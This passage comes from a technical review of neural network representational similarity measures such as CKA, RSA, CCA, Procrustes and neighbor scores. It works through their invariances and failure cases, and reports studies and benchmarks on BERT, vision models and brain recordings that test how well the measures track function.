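The choice of φ makes no difference to what a later layer can compute about a direction, as long as no direction is special. The proof applies to any symmetry g of the stimuli, such as a turn of the circle. Let h be the first code and f a readout from it, and let t(x) be the correct answer for stimulus x. Turning the code gives h(g⁻¹x), and the readout turns its answers to match:

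1. The average loss of the turned system is the average of ℓ(t(x), g f(h(g⁻¹x))) over all stimuli x.
2. Substitute x = gx′. The stimuli are equally common in every direction, so the average becomes that of ℓ(t(gx′), g f(h(x′))).
3. The task respects the symmetry, so t(gx′) = g t(x′).
4. Turning both the correct answer and the given one doesn't change the loss, which leaves ℓ(t(x′), f(h(x′))), the loss of the original system.

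The Gram matrices of the two codes agree for all stimuli only if a single rotation of the neurons' activities turns h(x) into h(g⁻¹x) for every x. Four neurons of this kind don't meet that condition. The CKA between the codes with φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees is 0.82 on the four stimuli, 0.89 on eight evenly spaced stimuli and 0.94 on the whole circle. The mean squared CCA correlation on the whole circle is lower, at 0.70, because the two codes differ mainly in weak directions and CCA gives these the same weight as strong ones. Invariance to invertible linear transformations doesn't help, because no such transformation turns one code into the other.

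Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth observed the same effect in networks trained on images. They also found that noise in training, or a penalty on activity, can make a code drift, changing its Gram matrix but not its function. They consider this sensitivity appropriate in some cases. For example, if a task treats vertical and horizontal edges differently from slanted ones, the angle φ matters and an index should detect it.

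If the symmetry is known, a researcher can correct for it by rotating one network's stimuli by different angles and reporting the highest score. In the example, recording the second code on stimuli rotated by 45 degrees gives exactly the first code's matrix, and CKA rises to 1. The shuffle test must then repeat this search in every shuffle.

### The same order of distances

Two representations can agree completely about which examples are closer together than others and still have a CKA near zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves this with a simple construction. Let K be the Gram matrix of n different vectors of length one, and replace every entry by

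K′ᵢⱼ = exp(β(Kᵢⱼ − 1))

K′ is again the Gram matrix of unit vectors. If D is a squared distance in the first representation, the new squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−βD/2). This increases with D, so the order of the distances and every point's nearest neighbors stay the same. As β grows, however, the off-diagonal entries shrink toward 0 and K′ approaches the identity. CKA then approaches its value for a comparison with orthogonal inputs, √(D_X/(n − 1)), where D_X is the effective dimension of the first representation.

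For 1,000 points evenly spaced around a circle, the scores are:

| β | Linear CKA | RSA, Euclidean then Spearman | Mutual k-nearest-neighbor, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| limit for very large β | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Different training objectives can produce such a distortion. The paper analyzes two contrastive objectives, which train a network to give paired inputs similar representations and other inputs different ones. In an idealized model with unlimited data, one objective recovers K and the other recovers K′ with β = 1/t, where t is the temperature parameter. The two learners rank all distances in the same order, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

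Trained networks do not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, and some of its predictions failed on them. The distortion explains very little of the difference between real image and language models. For 136 pairs, the researchers fitted one model's squared distances with a linear function of the other's, then allowed any increasing function. In the typical pair, the second fit explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy. For these models, a low CKA therefore reflects real differences in which examples are closer together.

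The same comparison is easy to run on any pair of networks with a low CKA. If RSA on Euclidean distances with Spearman correlation is close to 1, the distances between examples have nearly the same order in both networks, and only the spacing of the examples differs. If RSA is also low, the order differs too.

### Choosing an equivalence

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders several indices by how flexible a mapping they allow between two sets of neurons, from soft matching to Procrustes distance to linear regression. The table applies the same idea to common research questions.

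| Question | Differences to ignore | Suitable index |
|---|---|---|
| Do the networks contain the same neurons? | order and scale of the neurons | soft matching score |
| Do they arrange the examples in the same way? | rotation, shift and overall scale | debiased CKA, or Procrustes distance after centering and dividing by the norm |
| Can a linear layer get the same information from both? | any invertible linear map, and shift | held-out regression in both directions |
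| Do they agree on which examples are closest? | anything that preserves each example's neighbors | mutual k-nearest-neighbor score |
| Do they agree on the order of all distances? | any increasing function of the distances | RSA, Euclidean then Spearman |

Whether two representations count as equivalent can depend on the data. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations would mix the scales, so a rotated copy isn't equivalent to the original, even though most indices score the two as identical.

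The 2025 comparison also merges several indices into one consensus score to find relations that all of them support. The result depends less on the choice of any one index, but it is unclear which representations the merged score treats as equivalent. It is guaranteed to treat two representations as identical only when every index in it does. If the indices are as strict as soft matching, that guarantee covers little more than reorderings of the neurons.

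## Testing on different pairs

A different pair is two representations that a researcher knows in advance to differ in the respect that matters. If an index scores such a pair as nearly identical, it can't detect that difference, a failure that tests on equivalent pairs can't reveal.

It is hard to know whether two representations really differ, because a large change to the activations may leave the network's behavior intact and a small one may ruin it. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt change a network, measure the effect on its behavior separately, and only then look at the index. A good index should respond to changes that affect behavior and not to others. To decide whether a response is large, they compare it with the average difference between networks that vary only in their random starting points.

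### Deleting principal components

Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT base, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, and deleted its principal components, starting with the weakest. To measure the effect, they trained a linear classifier to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. With all the components, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The table shows how much they had to delete before each index showed a bigger change than training from a new random starting point causes.

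| Index | Components deleted | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

With CKA, only about 23 of the 768 components were left at that point. The formulas explain why. Let Xᵣ be a copy of X that keeps the r strongest components, and let λᵢ be the variance along component i. Then

CKA(X, Xᵣ) = √( Σᵢ≤ᵣ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² )

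Procrustes distance, after dividing each matrix by its norm, depends on the variances themselves instead of their squares:

d² = 2 − 2√( Σᵢ≤ᵣ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ )

Suppose the variances of a representation's 768 principal components are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768. The ten strongest components then account for 41 percent of the variance but 94 percent of the squared variance. Deleting the other 758 lowers CKA only to 0.97, while the Procrustes distance rises to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

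The result for PWCCA depends on how the software averages the canonical correlations. The truncated copy spans part of the original's space, so the remaining correlations all equal 1. The score can fall only if the program averages over all 768 directions of the original layer and counts the missing ones as zero. A program that averages over the narrower matrix would return 1 no matter how much was deleted.

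CKA fails as a measure of what a linear classifier can read from a layer. The deleted components were not just noise here, since the classifier lost 17 percentage points of accuracy without them. Kornblith and colleagues would reply that they designed CKA to give little weight to weak directions, which may be mostly noise. That is a fair answer if the question is whether two layers arrange the examples in broadly the same way.

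PWCCA has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. The PWCCA distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of the other was larger than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. They suggest that random starting weights mainly affect the weak components, which CCA weights too heavily.

### Correlating the scores with accuracy

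A threshold gives only one number per index, so Ding and colleagues also built a graded test:

1. Collect many representations that vary in some way, such as in their random starting point.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

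The table gives Spearman correlations for part of the results. Where several layers were tested, the values are averages over layers.

| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting point of BERT | sentiment classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and starting point | sentiment classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
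| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | stress test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | stress test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Starting point of an image network | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | too few examples |

No index was the best on every row, but Procrustes distance was always close to the best on the first three. On the last three, none of the indices was very useful. One reason may be that accuracy varied less among those models. In the third row, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent.

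The third row also casts doubt on the baseline in the deletion test. The researchers computed the distances from activations on ordinary sentences, yet these distances partly predicted how the models would do on the misleading ones. Some of the variation between random seeds therefore reflects real differences in behavior, which an index that ignored all of that variation would fail to measure.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) later found a similar role for strong components in larger language models. In Llama 2 chat models, the CKA between neighboring layers closely followed how well their top three principal components matched. This pattern disappeared when the comparison included the top ten. A CKA heat map of such a model may therefore reflect only three of several thousand directions.

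### Moving points without changing the labels

Some changes leave a network's abilities intact but alter its geometry a great deal. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a very simple one. Take a centered matrix X, leave a fraction ρ of its rows in place, and shift all the others by a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted matrix approaches

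limit = ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖xᵢ‖²) × √D

Here m is the mean of the rows that stayed in place, xᵢ is row i, and D is the effective dimension of X. The limit follows in a few steps:

1. For very large c, the shift dwarfs all other variation, so the shifted matrix acts like a single neuron z with one value for the moved rows and another for the rest.
2. After centering, z is cρ on the moved rows and −c(1 − ρ) on the others, so ‖z‖² = nρ(1 − ρ)c².
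3. The rows of X sum to zero, which gives Xᵀz = −cnρm.
4. By the definition of D, ‖XᵀX‖ equals n times the mean of ‖xᵢ‖², divided by √D.
5. Substituting these into ‖Xᵀz‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖z‖²) gives the limit.

To illustrate this, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centers 1.1 apart, and moved one cloud away from the other in a random direction. Here ρ is 0.5, m has length 0.55, the mean squared length is 83.6 and D is about 940, so the limit is 0.11. The measured CKA fell below 0.2 after a fairly short move, even though the points within each cloud kept the same positions relative to one another. CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell, unless the kernel was very narrow.

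CCA would hardly change, because any weighted sum of the neurons has the same values before and after the shift if its weights are perpendicular to the shift. At least 999 of the 1,000 canonical correlations would therefore stay at 1.

A trained network gave the same result. The team took a small CIFAR-10 network's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 training images and found the boundaries that best separated the ten classes. They then moved some of the representations in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and altered sets dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still labeled more than 90 percent of the images correctly from either set.

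Even one outlier can have this effect, but it has to be extreme. As a single point of average length moves farther away, CKA approaches √D/(n − 1), which is 0.0003 for 10,000 points and an effective dimension of 10. But the point must move about 56 times the typical length of a response just to lower CKA to 0.71. If half the points move together in a new direction, they need to move only 1.1 typical lengths, provided the split is unrelated to the layer's existing structure. The practical risk therefore comes mostly from groups of examples that shift together, or from rare examples with very large activations. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced blocks of high CKA in large networks to a few dominant images.

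They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA heat maps while keeping their original outputs. Raising the similarity between the first and last layers, or between all layers, reduced accuracy only slightly. In the network with high similarity between all layers, training had pushed part of one class away from everything else, the same kind of shift as in the theorem.

CKA worked correctly in all of these cases, because it compares how the examples are arranged, and the arrangement had changed. But anyone who concluded from a low score that the networks classify differently would be wrong. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA, since such shifts may never arise in many applications. They urge caution mainly when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced.

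### How much freedom a function leaves

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) later worked out, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, how far a representation can vary while the function stays fixed. They analyze networks with two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x. The second layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the hidden layer. The first layer can also vary in how it treats input directions that don't matter to the task. Together, these two freedoms allow the hidden representation to have almost any Gram matrix.

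Nonlinear networks can also differ in their hidden activations while predicting the same labels. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until the matrix of its hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a picture, resembled two elephants. The adjusted network still predicted the same label for every training image.

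Duplicating neurons is another way to change CKA without changing the function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive linear CKA to zero between networks that compute the same function. The four pictures of red and blue circles and squares show how. Let one network have m copies of the color neuron x and one shape neuron y, and let the other have one color neuron and m shape neurons. The next layer can compensate by dividing its weights among the copies. The Gram matrices are mxxᵀ + yyᵀ and xxᵀ + myyᵀ, so

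CKA = 2m / (m² + 1)

This is 1 for m = 1, 0.20 for m = 10 and 0.02 for m = 100. The same paper shows that CKA returns to 1 when one removes the duplicates and other redundancy and puts the features on a common scale.

Training can also lower the CKA between language models while leaving their outputs very similar. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports this for models trained with an added penalty for having high CKA with one another. The gradients of the language modeling loss still had high CKA, whereas the same penalty did change the gradients of image classifiers.

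Braun and colleagues' theory also supports a limited defense of CKA. Among all the weights that solve a task, those with the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² share the same Gram matrix, which the training data determine. The same is true of those with the smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², although their Gram matrix is usually different. If training leads two networks to the same kind of minimal solution, a Gram-based index reflects their function. Random noise in the weights favors the second kind, because the expected error grows with the second sum. But good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs doesn't rule out arbitrary representations.

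Ordinary training often favors small weights, so CKA may reflect function much better in real networks than in the constructed ones. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between CKA and how language models behave when they interact, for four versions of CKA and two ways of combining layers. These trends don't contradict the counterexamples, which show only that a CKA score doesn't guarantee anything about function.

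### Data built to score high

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to raise their similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains until it was close to 1. As the score rose, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the variables of the monkey's task from the artificial data.

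In one experiment, monkeys watched colored moving dots and had to attend to either their color or their motion. Even when artificial data had a CKA near 1 with recordings from the frontal eye field, decoding which feature the monkey was attending to was less accurate from the artificial data than from the recordings. The same happened with ordinary regression scored on the examples used for the fit and, for some settings, with regularized regression scored on held-out conditions.

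No single threshold marked a good score. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90 percent of the way from chance to its level on the real recordings. In a similar experiment on the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index. For an angular version of Procrustes distance, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal cortex and 0.8 for the frontal eye field.

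Strong components explain most of this. Suppose the recordings have two components, the second with a tenth of the first's variance, and the task variable lies entirely in the second. Artificial data that reproduce only the first component get these scores:

| Index | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 |
| Regression R², recordings from artificial data | 0.91 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.80 |

The angular score is 1 − (2/π) arccos(q), where q is √(1/1.1) = 0.95 in this example. Part of its apparent advantage comes from the arccosine rescaling, which spreads out values near 1 but never changes which of two pairs scores higher. The rest comes from using variances instead of their squares, which can change the order.

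Cloos and colleagues calculated that replacing a single component k with noise of equal variance lowers CKA by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ² and q by about λₖ/Σλᵢ. With an effective dimension of 5, replacing a component that holds 1 percent of the variance lowers CKA by only 0.0005, compared with 0.01 for q. They also optimized pairs of indices together on the frontal eye field data. A high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could still vary widely when CKA was high.

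The defense of CKA here rests on its relation to linear readouts. As *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, many similarity indices amount to comparisons of the best linear readouts from two representations. For CKA, this is easy to show. Let K and L be the two centered Gram matrices and z a list of n random target values, independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A heavily regularized linear regression predicts values proportional to Kz from the first network and Lz from the second. Averaging over z gives

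CKA = E[(Kz)ᵀ(Lz)] / √(E‖Kz‖² E‖Lz‖²)

CKA measures how well two networks' readouts agree on average over random tasks. This average can be close to 1 even when the readouts disagree about a particular variable, such as what a monkey was attending to. A researcher who cares about that variable should decode it directly.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter notion of similarity. It defines representational similarity as functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, and proves that two representations similar in this sense are also similar for every task whose answer is determined by the input. A CKA of 0.99 does not guarantee this, because the missing part may contain what a task needs.

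Ordinary networks aren't trained to maximize their CKA with a brain, and Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly reflect the optimization method. Their artificial data show that a high score is possible without the relevant information, but provide little evidence of how often this happens with real models.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two pictures that look alike will usually produce similar responses in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, that this can make similarity scores misleading. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10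 scored only 0.95.

Correcting for matrix size doesn't solve this problem. The random networks' responses really are related, because both depend on the same images, and shuffling the images would destroy that relation. Cui and colleagues instead remove the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs predict:

1. Compute K⁰, the Gram matrix of the raw inputs.
2. Replace K by K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ‖K⁰‖², and do the same for L.
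3. Set any negative eigenvalues of the results to zero, so that they are valid Gram matrices again, and rescale.
4. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

The correction reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained one.

For a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 others trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. When the random networks were made by adding noise, ordinary CKA identified nearly all the trained pairs in the first two blocks of layers and none after that. Corrected CKA identified all of them in the first four blocks. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4 percent of the pairs. They suspect that deep layers differ because the two data sets contain different classes.

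The correction helped most when the inputs came from different sources. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text and compared each result with the original model. They expected a larger change for languages that a separate classifier could more easily distinguish from English. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. In the test of predicting accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

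Davari and colleagues found the same early-layer effect without adding noise to the weights. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, but their filters looked very different, and their features were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on those layers.

A defender of CKA can argue that similarity inherited from the input is still similarity. If two layers both preserve the distances between pictures, a later layer in either network can use those distances, whatever their origin. On this view, a CKA of 0.99 is correct but isn't evidence that the networks learned the same thing. The correction also has a drawback, since some of the input distances a trained network preserves may be useful to it, and subtracting K⁰ removes their contribution along with the rest. Reporting the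 score of untrained networks next to the uncorrected score avoids this problem, as it does in comparisons of trained and random weights.

### Identical representations, unrelated updates

In the last kind of pair, the representations are identical, so CKA is 1. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) considers two tasks that share a network up to its final linear layer, called the head. Sweeney asks whether learning one task changes the head in a way that helps with the other.

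For one example, let a be the vector of activations that enters the head, and let e be the error, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The gradient for the head's weights is eaᵀ. For a second example with activations a′ and error e′, the dot product of the two gradients is

(aᵀa′)(eᵀe′)

Similar activations make the first factor large, but the product is still zero if the errors are perpendicular. In the four-picture example, the head could have four outputs, for circle, square, red and blue, with one task using only the first two and the other only the last two. If the network gives each of a task's two options probability 0.5 for a red circle, the errors are (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for the shape task and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) for the color task. Their dot product is 0, as it is for any pair of examples with one from each task. The two tasks' updates to the head are therefore perpendicular.

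Sweeney measures this overlap by head Fisher alignment, the cosine between the two tasks' matrices of average squared gradients, E[ggᵀ], where g is the gradient written as one long vector. It is 0 for the two tasks and 1 for a task compared with itself. Since the activations are the same in both comparisons, no index that uses only activations, such as CKA, RSA or SVCCA, can tell the two comparisons apart.

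The example with separate outputs is artificial, so Sweeney also tested Llama 3.1 8B with its full vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The prompts for three question sets all ended in "The answer is", and only the pair of answer words varied, for example Yes and No or True and False. The model processes the prompt before it sees the answer, so its activations were the same for every pair of words. Yet fine-tuning on one pair helped much more with some of the other pairs than with others. Choosing the best source by activation similarity was right 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Choosing by an estimate of head Fisher alignment was right 66.7 percent of the time, and choosing by the errors alone was right slightly more often, 72.2 percent of the time.

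Activation similarity worked well when the texts differed. Across 100 kinds of text, it picked the best of 24 candidate sources 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.7 percent for the estimate of Fisher alignment. The activation similarity measure was related to CKA but uncentered.

CKA correctly gives the identical representations a score of 1. The head's errors are not part of the representation, so we should not expect an index of representations to reflect them. Sweeney does not claim that CKA is useless for predicting transfer, and notes that the result does not rule out other ways for one task to help another, such as retraining the head. To predict what fine-tuning will do, a researcher needs information about the errors as well as the activations.

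## Testing whether an index can rank models

An index can give sensible scores to individual pairs and still be useless for ranking, because a ranking depends on the differences between scores. To test whether an index can rank models, a researcher needs a set of models with a known grouping or order, and a measure of how well the scores match that grouping or order.

### Measuring how well scores separate groups

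Suppose the models fall into families, and pairs within a family should score higher than pairs from different families. The measure d′ (d-prime) divides the gap between the two average scores by their typical spread:

d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √( (σ²_within + σ²_between) / 2 )

An index that averages 0.950 within families and 0.940 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in both groups, has a d′ of 0.010/0.002 = 5. A second index that averages 0.60 and 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, has a d′ of 2. The second index has the wider range, but the first orders pairs more reliably. If the scores follow normal distributions, a random within-family pair scores higher than a random between-family pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 99.98 percent for the first index and 92 percent for the second.

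d′ does not depend on the level or range of the scores. Replacing every score s with c + ms, where m is positive, multiplies both the gap and the standard deviations by m, and c cancels. A chance score that is the same for every pair rescales the scores in this way, into a narrower range near 1, so it does not change d′ by itself. Chance scores that differ between models can distort the ranking, as when a wider but unrelated model outranks a narrower one. For a constant index, d′ is undefined (0/0).

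The silhouette score works with distances instead. For model i, let a be its average distance to the rest of its family and b its average distance to the models of another family:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette ranges from −1 to 1 and is averaged over all models to give the result for an index. If distance is one minus the score, the first index above has a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, giving a silhouette of 0.17. The second has a = 0.40 and b = 0.60, giving a silhouette of 0.33. The second index therefore has the higher silhouette, while the first has the higher d′. d′ is the better guide to whether a ranking would be reliable, because the silhouette compares the gap with the distances themselves and ignores how much the scores vary.

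A third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the share of comparisons in which a within-family pair outscores a between-family pair. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so applying an increasing transformation to an index doesn't change it.

### Six families of vision models

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied all three measures to 35 image networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The families were convolutional networks, 14 trained with labels and four without (self-supervised); vision transformers, four trained with labels and five self-supervised; and four models each of ConvNeXt and Swin, two designs that mix convolutional and transformer features. They compared the networks at the layer before the classifier, using 50,000 images.

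| Index | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching score | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The companion study, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, added linear CKA at 3.91, PWCCA at 1.55 and SVCCA at 1.02. Among the indices that fit a mapping between neurons, separation drops as the mapping becomes more flexible. Matrix shape can't explain the drop, because with 50,000 images even an unrelated predictor with 4,096 neurons would reach an R² of only about 0.08. More likely, the families differ mainly in ways that a flexible mapping can undo.

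The d′ values make the indices look better than the AUC does. For normal distributions, a d′ of 3.95 corresponds to an AUC of 0.997, above the 0.93 that Wu and colleagues found for RSA. The likely reason is that d′ compares two families at a time and then averages, while the AUC pools all the pairs. Two members of a varied family may be less alike than two members of different but similar families. A researcher who used a single cutoff for "same family" would therefore make more mistakes than d′ would lead them to expect.

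The companion study built its consensus score by turning each index's scores into a network of links between models. It then repeatedly updated each network using the average of the others, so that links supported by several indices grew stronger. The consensus score had a d′ of 12.42, about three times the best value for a single index. The practical gain is smaller than it looks, because two normal distributions with a d′ of 4 already have almost no overlap. The consensus score for two models also depends on the other 33 models in the set, so adding a model can change it.

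The researchers ran the same test on brain scans of four people who had seen 1,000 photographs, treating each visual region as a family. They left out SVCCA and PWCCA because the scans had so many voxels relative to the number of images that both indices were too high. The other indices ranked in mostly the same order as before, with geometry-based indices ahead of flexible mappings.

### Are families the right target?

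As in the tests on known architectures, a good index may fail to separate two families of models because they have learned much the same thing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on human intuition about which models belong together. In the merged scores, self-supervised convolutional networks grouped more closely with self-supervised transformers than with convolutional networks trained on labels, and ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. If the training method shapes a representation more than the architecture does, an index that correctly reflects this will get a lower d′.

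Changing the ground truth can reverse the ranking of the indices. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* rescales the neurons of a trained network and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, which leaves the network's function exactly the same. None of the eight indices that returned a value treated the two versions as fully equivalent. Plain CCA and PWCCA would, but PWCCA was among the worst at separating families. A high d′ shows that an index responds to whatever distinguishes the chosen groups, but whether it should respond to that depends on the research question.

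### Six tests in three domains

The benchmark *ReSi* uses several ground truths instead of one. It covers 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. Its six tests are:

1. Accuracy difference: among ten models that differ only in their random seeds, less similar pairs should differ more in accuracy.
2. Output difference: less similar pairs should also differ more in the probabilities they predict for individual examples.
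3. Random labels: models trained with the same share of random labels should resemble each other more than models trained with different shares.
4. Shortcuts: the same should hold for models whose training data contained a marker that gave away the correct label equally often.
5. Augmentation: the same should hold for models trained with equally strong distortions of their inputs.
6. Layer order: within a network, nearby layers should be more alike than distant ones.

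Tests 1, 2 and 6 use a rank correlation. The others use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every within-group pair scores above every between-group pair. Random guessing gives an area roughly equal to the share of pairs that are within-group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five models and 0.17 for five groups of five. The areas are therefore comparable within a column of the table below, but not across columns.

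Each cell gives the result for BERT on movie reviews, then for the image network ResNet18. Higher is always better.

| Index | Accuracy | Output | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06, 0.36 | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| RSA | −0.23, 0.06 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.97 |
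| Procrustes, unit norms | −0.14, 0.21 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.33, −0.02 | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.35, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.11 |
| Jaccard | 0.17, −0.11 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.55 |
| Concentricity difference | 0.12, −0.11 | −0.02, −0.29 | 0.96, 0.81 | 0.27, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.43 | 0.96, −0.78 |

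Jaccard similarity is closely related to the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score. It divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct examples in the two neighbor lists combined.

No index ranked first in every domain. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best choice for vision, and neighbor-based indices also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance stayed in the top half in every domain. RSA separated the vision families best but did not stand out overall.

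The last row of the table shows that an index can do well on a group-based test without checking whether two networks respond alike to the same example. Concentricity measures how tightly a network's responses cluster around their average direction, and the index is the difference between two networks' concentricity. Shuffling the examples would leave this index unchanged, yet it sorted BERT models by their share of random labels far better than CKA did. As with layer matching, a researcher should therefore shuffle the examples and check whether the index still separates the groups.

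Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of index in some tests. Dividing each matrix by its norm lowered the Procrustes result on BERT's random labels from 0.86 to 0.49.

The benchmark is limited because it uses only the last hidden layer and cannot fully control what a model learns. Two models trained on different shares of random labels might still end up with similar representations. The correlations with accuracy are also imprecise, because the 45 pairs are not independent, with each of the ten models appearing in nine of them.

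### Do vision and language models converge?

A well-known ranking shows how much these choices can matter. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that more capable language models are more similar to vision models, and proposed that all networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. In their comparison, row i of one matrix is the vision model's response to a picture, and row i of the other is the language model's response to its caption.

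Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs. For each pair, they computed the similarity between every layer of one model and every layer of the other and, like Huh and colleagues, kept the highest score.

Taking the highest score across layer pairs favors deeper models, because they have more pairs. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA rose steadily as the number of layers per model grew from two to 128. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum did not remove the effect. Gröger and colleagues therefore found the highest score across layer pairs in every shuffle and calibrated the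 real maximum against these shuffled maxima.

They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability ranking. The Procrustes row covers only the 48 pairs with DINOv2, a family of self-supervised vision models.

| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
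| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that models converge on which examples are neighbors but not on their overall geometry. The overall geometries are still related, since all 204 pairs were significantly similar by both kinds of index, but the rise in their similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

Calibration could hardly have changed the neighbor score's correlation, because it subtracts nearly the same small number from every score. The chance score is 0.01 for every pair of models, and the standard deviation for unrelated layers is about 0.001, so even the best of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would score only about 0.013. The result shows that width and depth did not create the neighbor trend, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

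The correlation of 0.45 is also hard to interpret because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The choice of vision models matters too. On the DINOv2 pairs alone, the same index (listed under its older name, RV coefficient) fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

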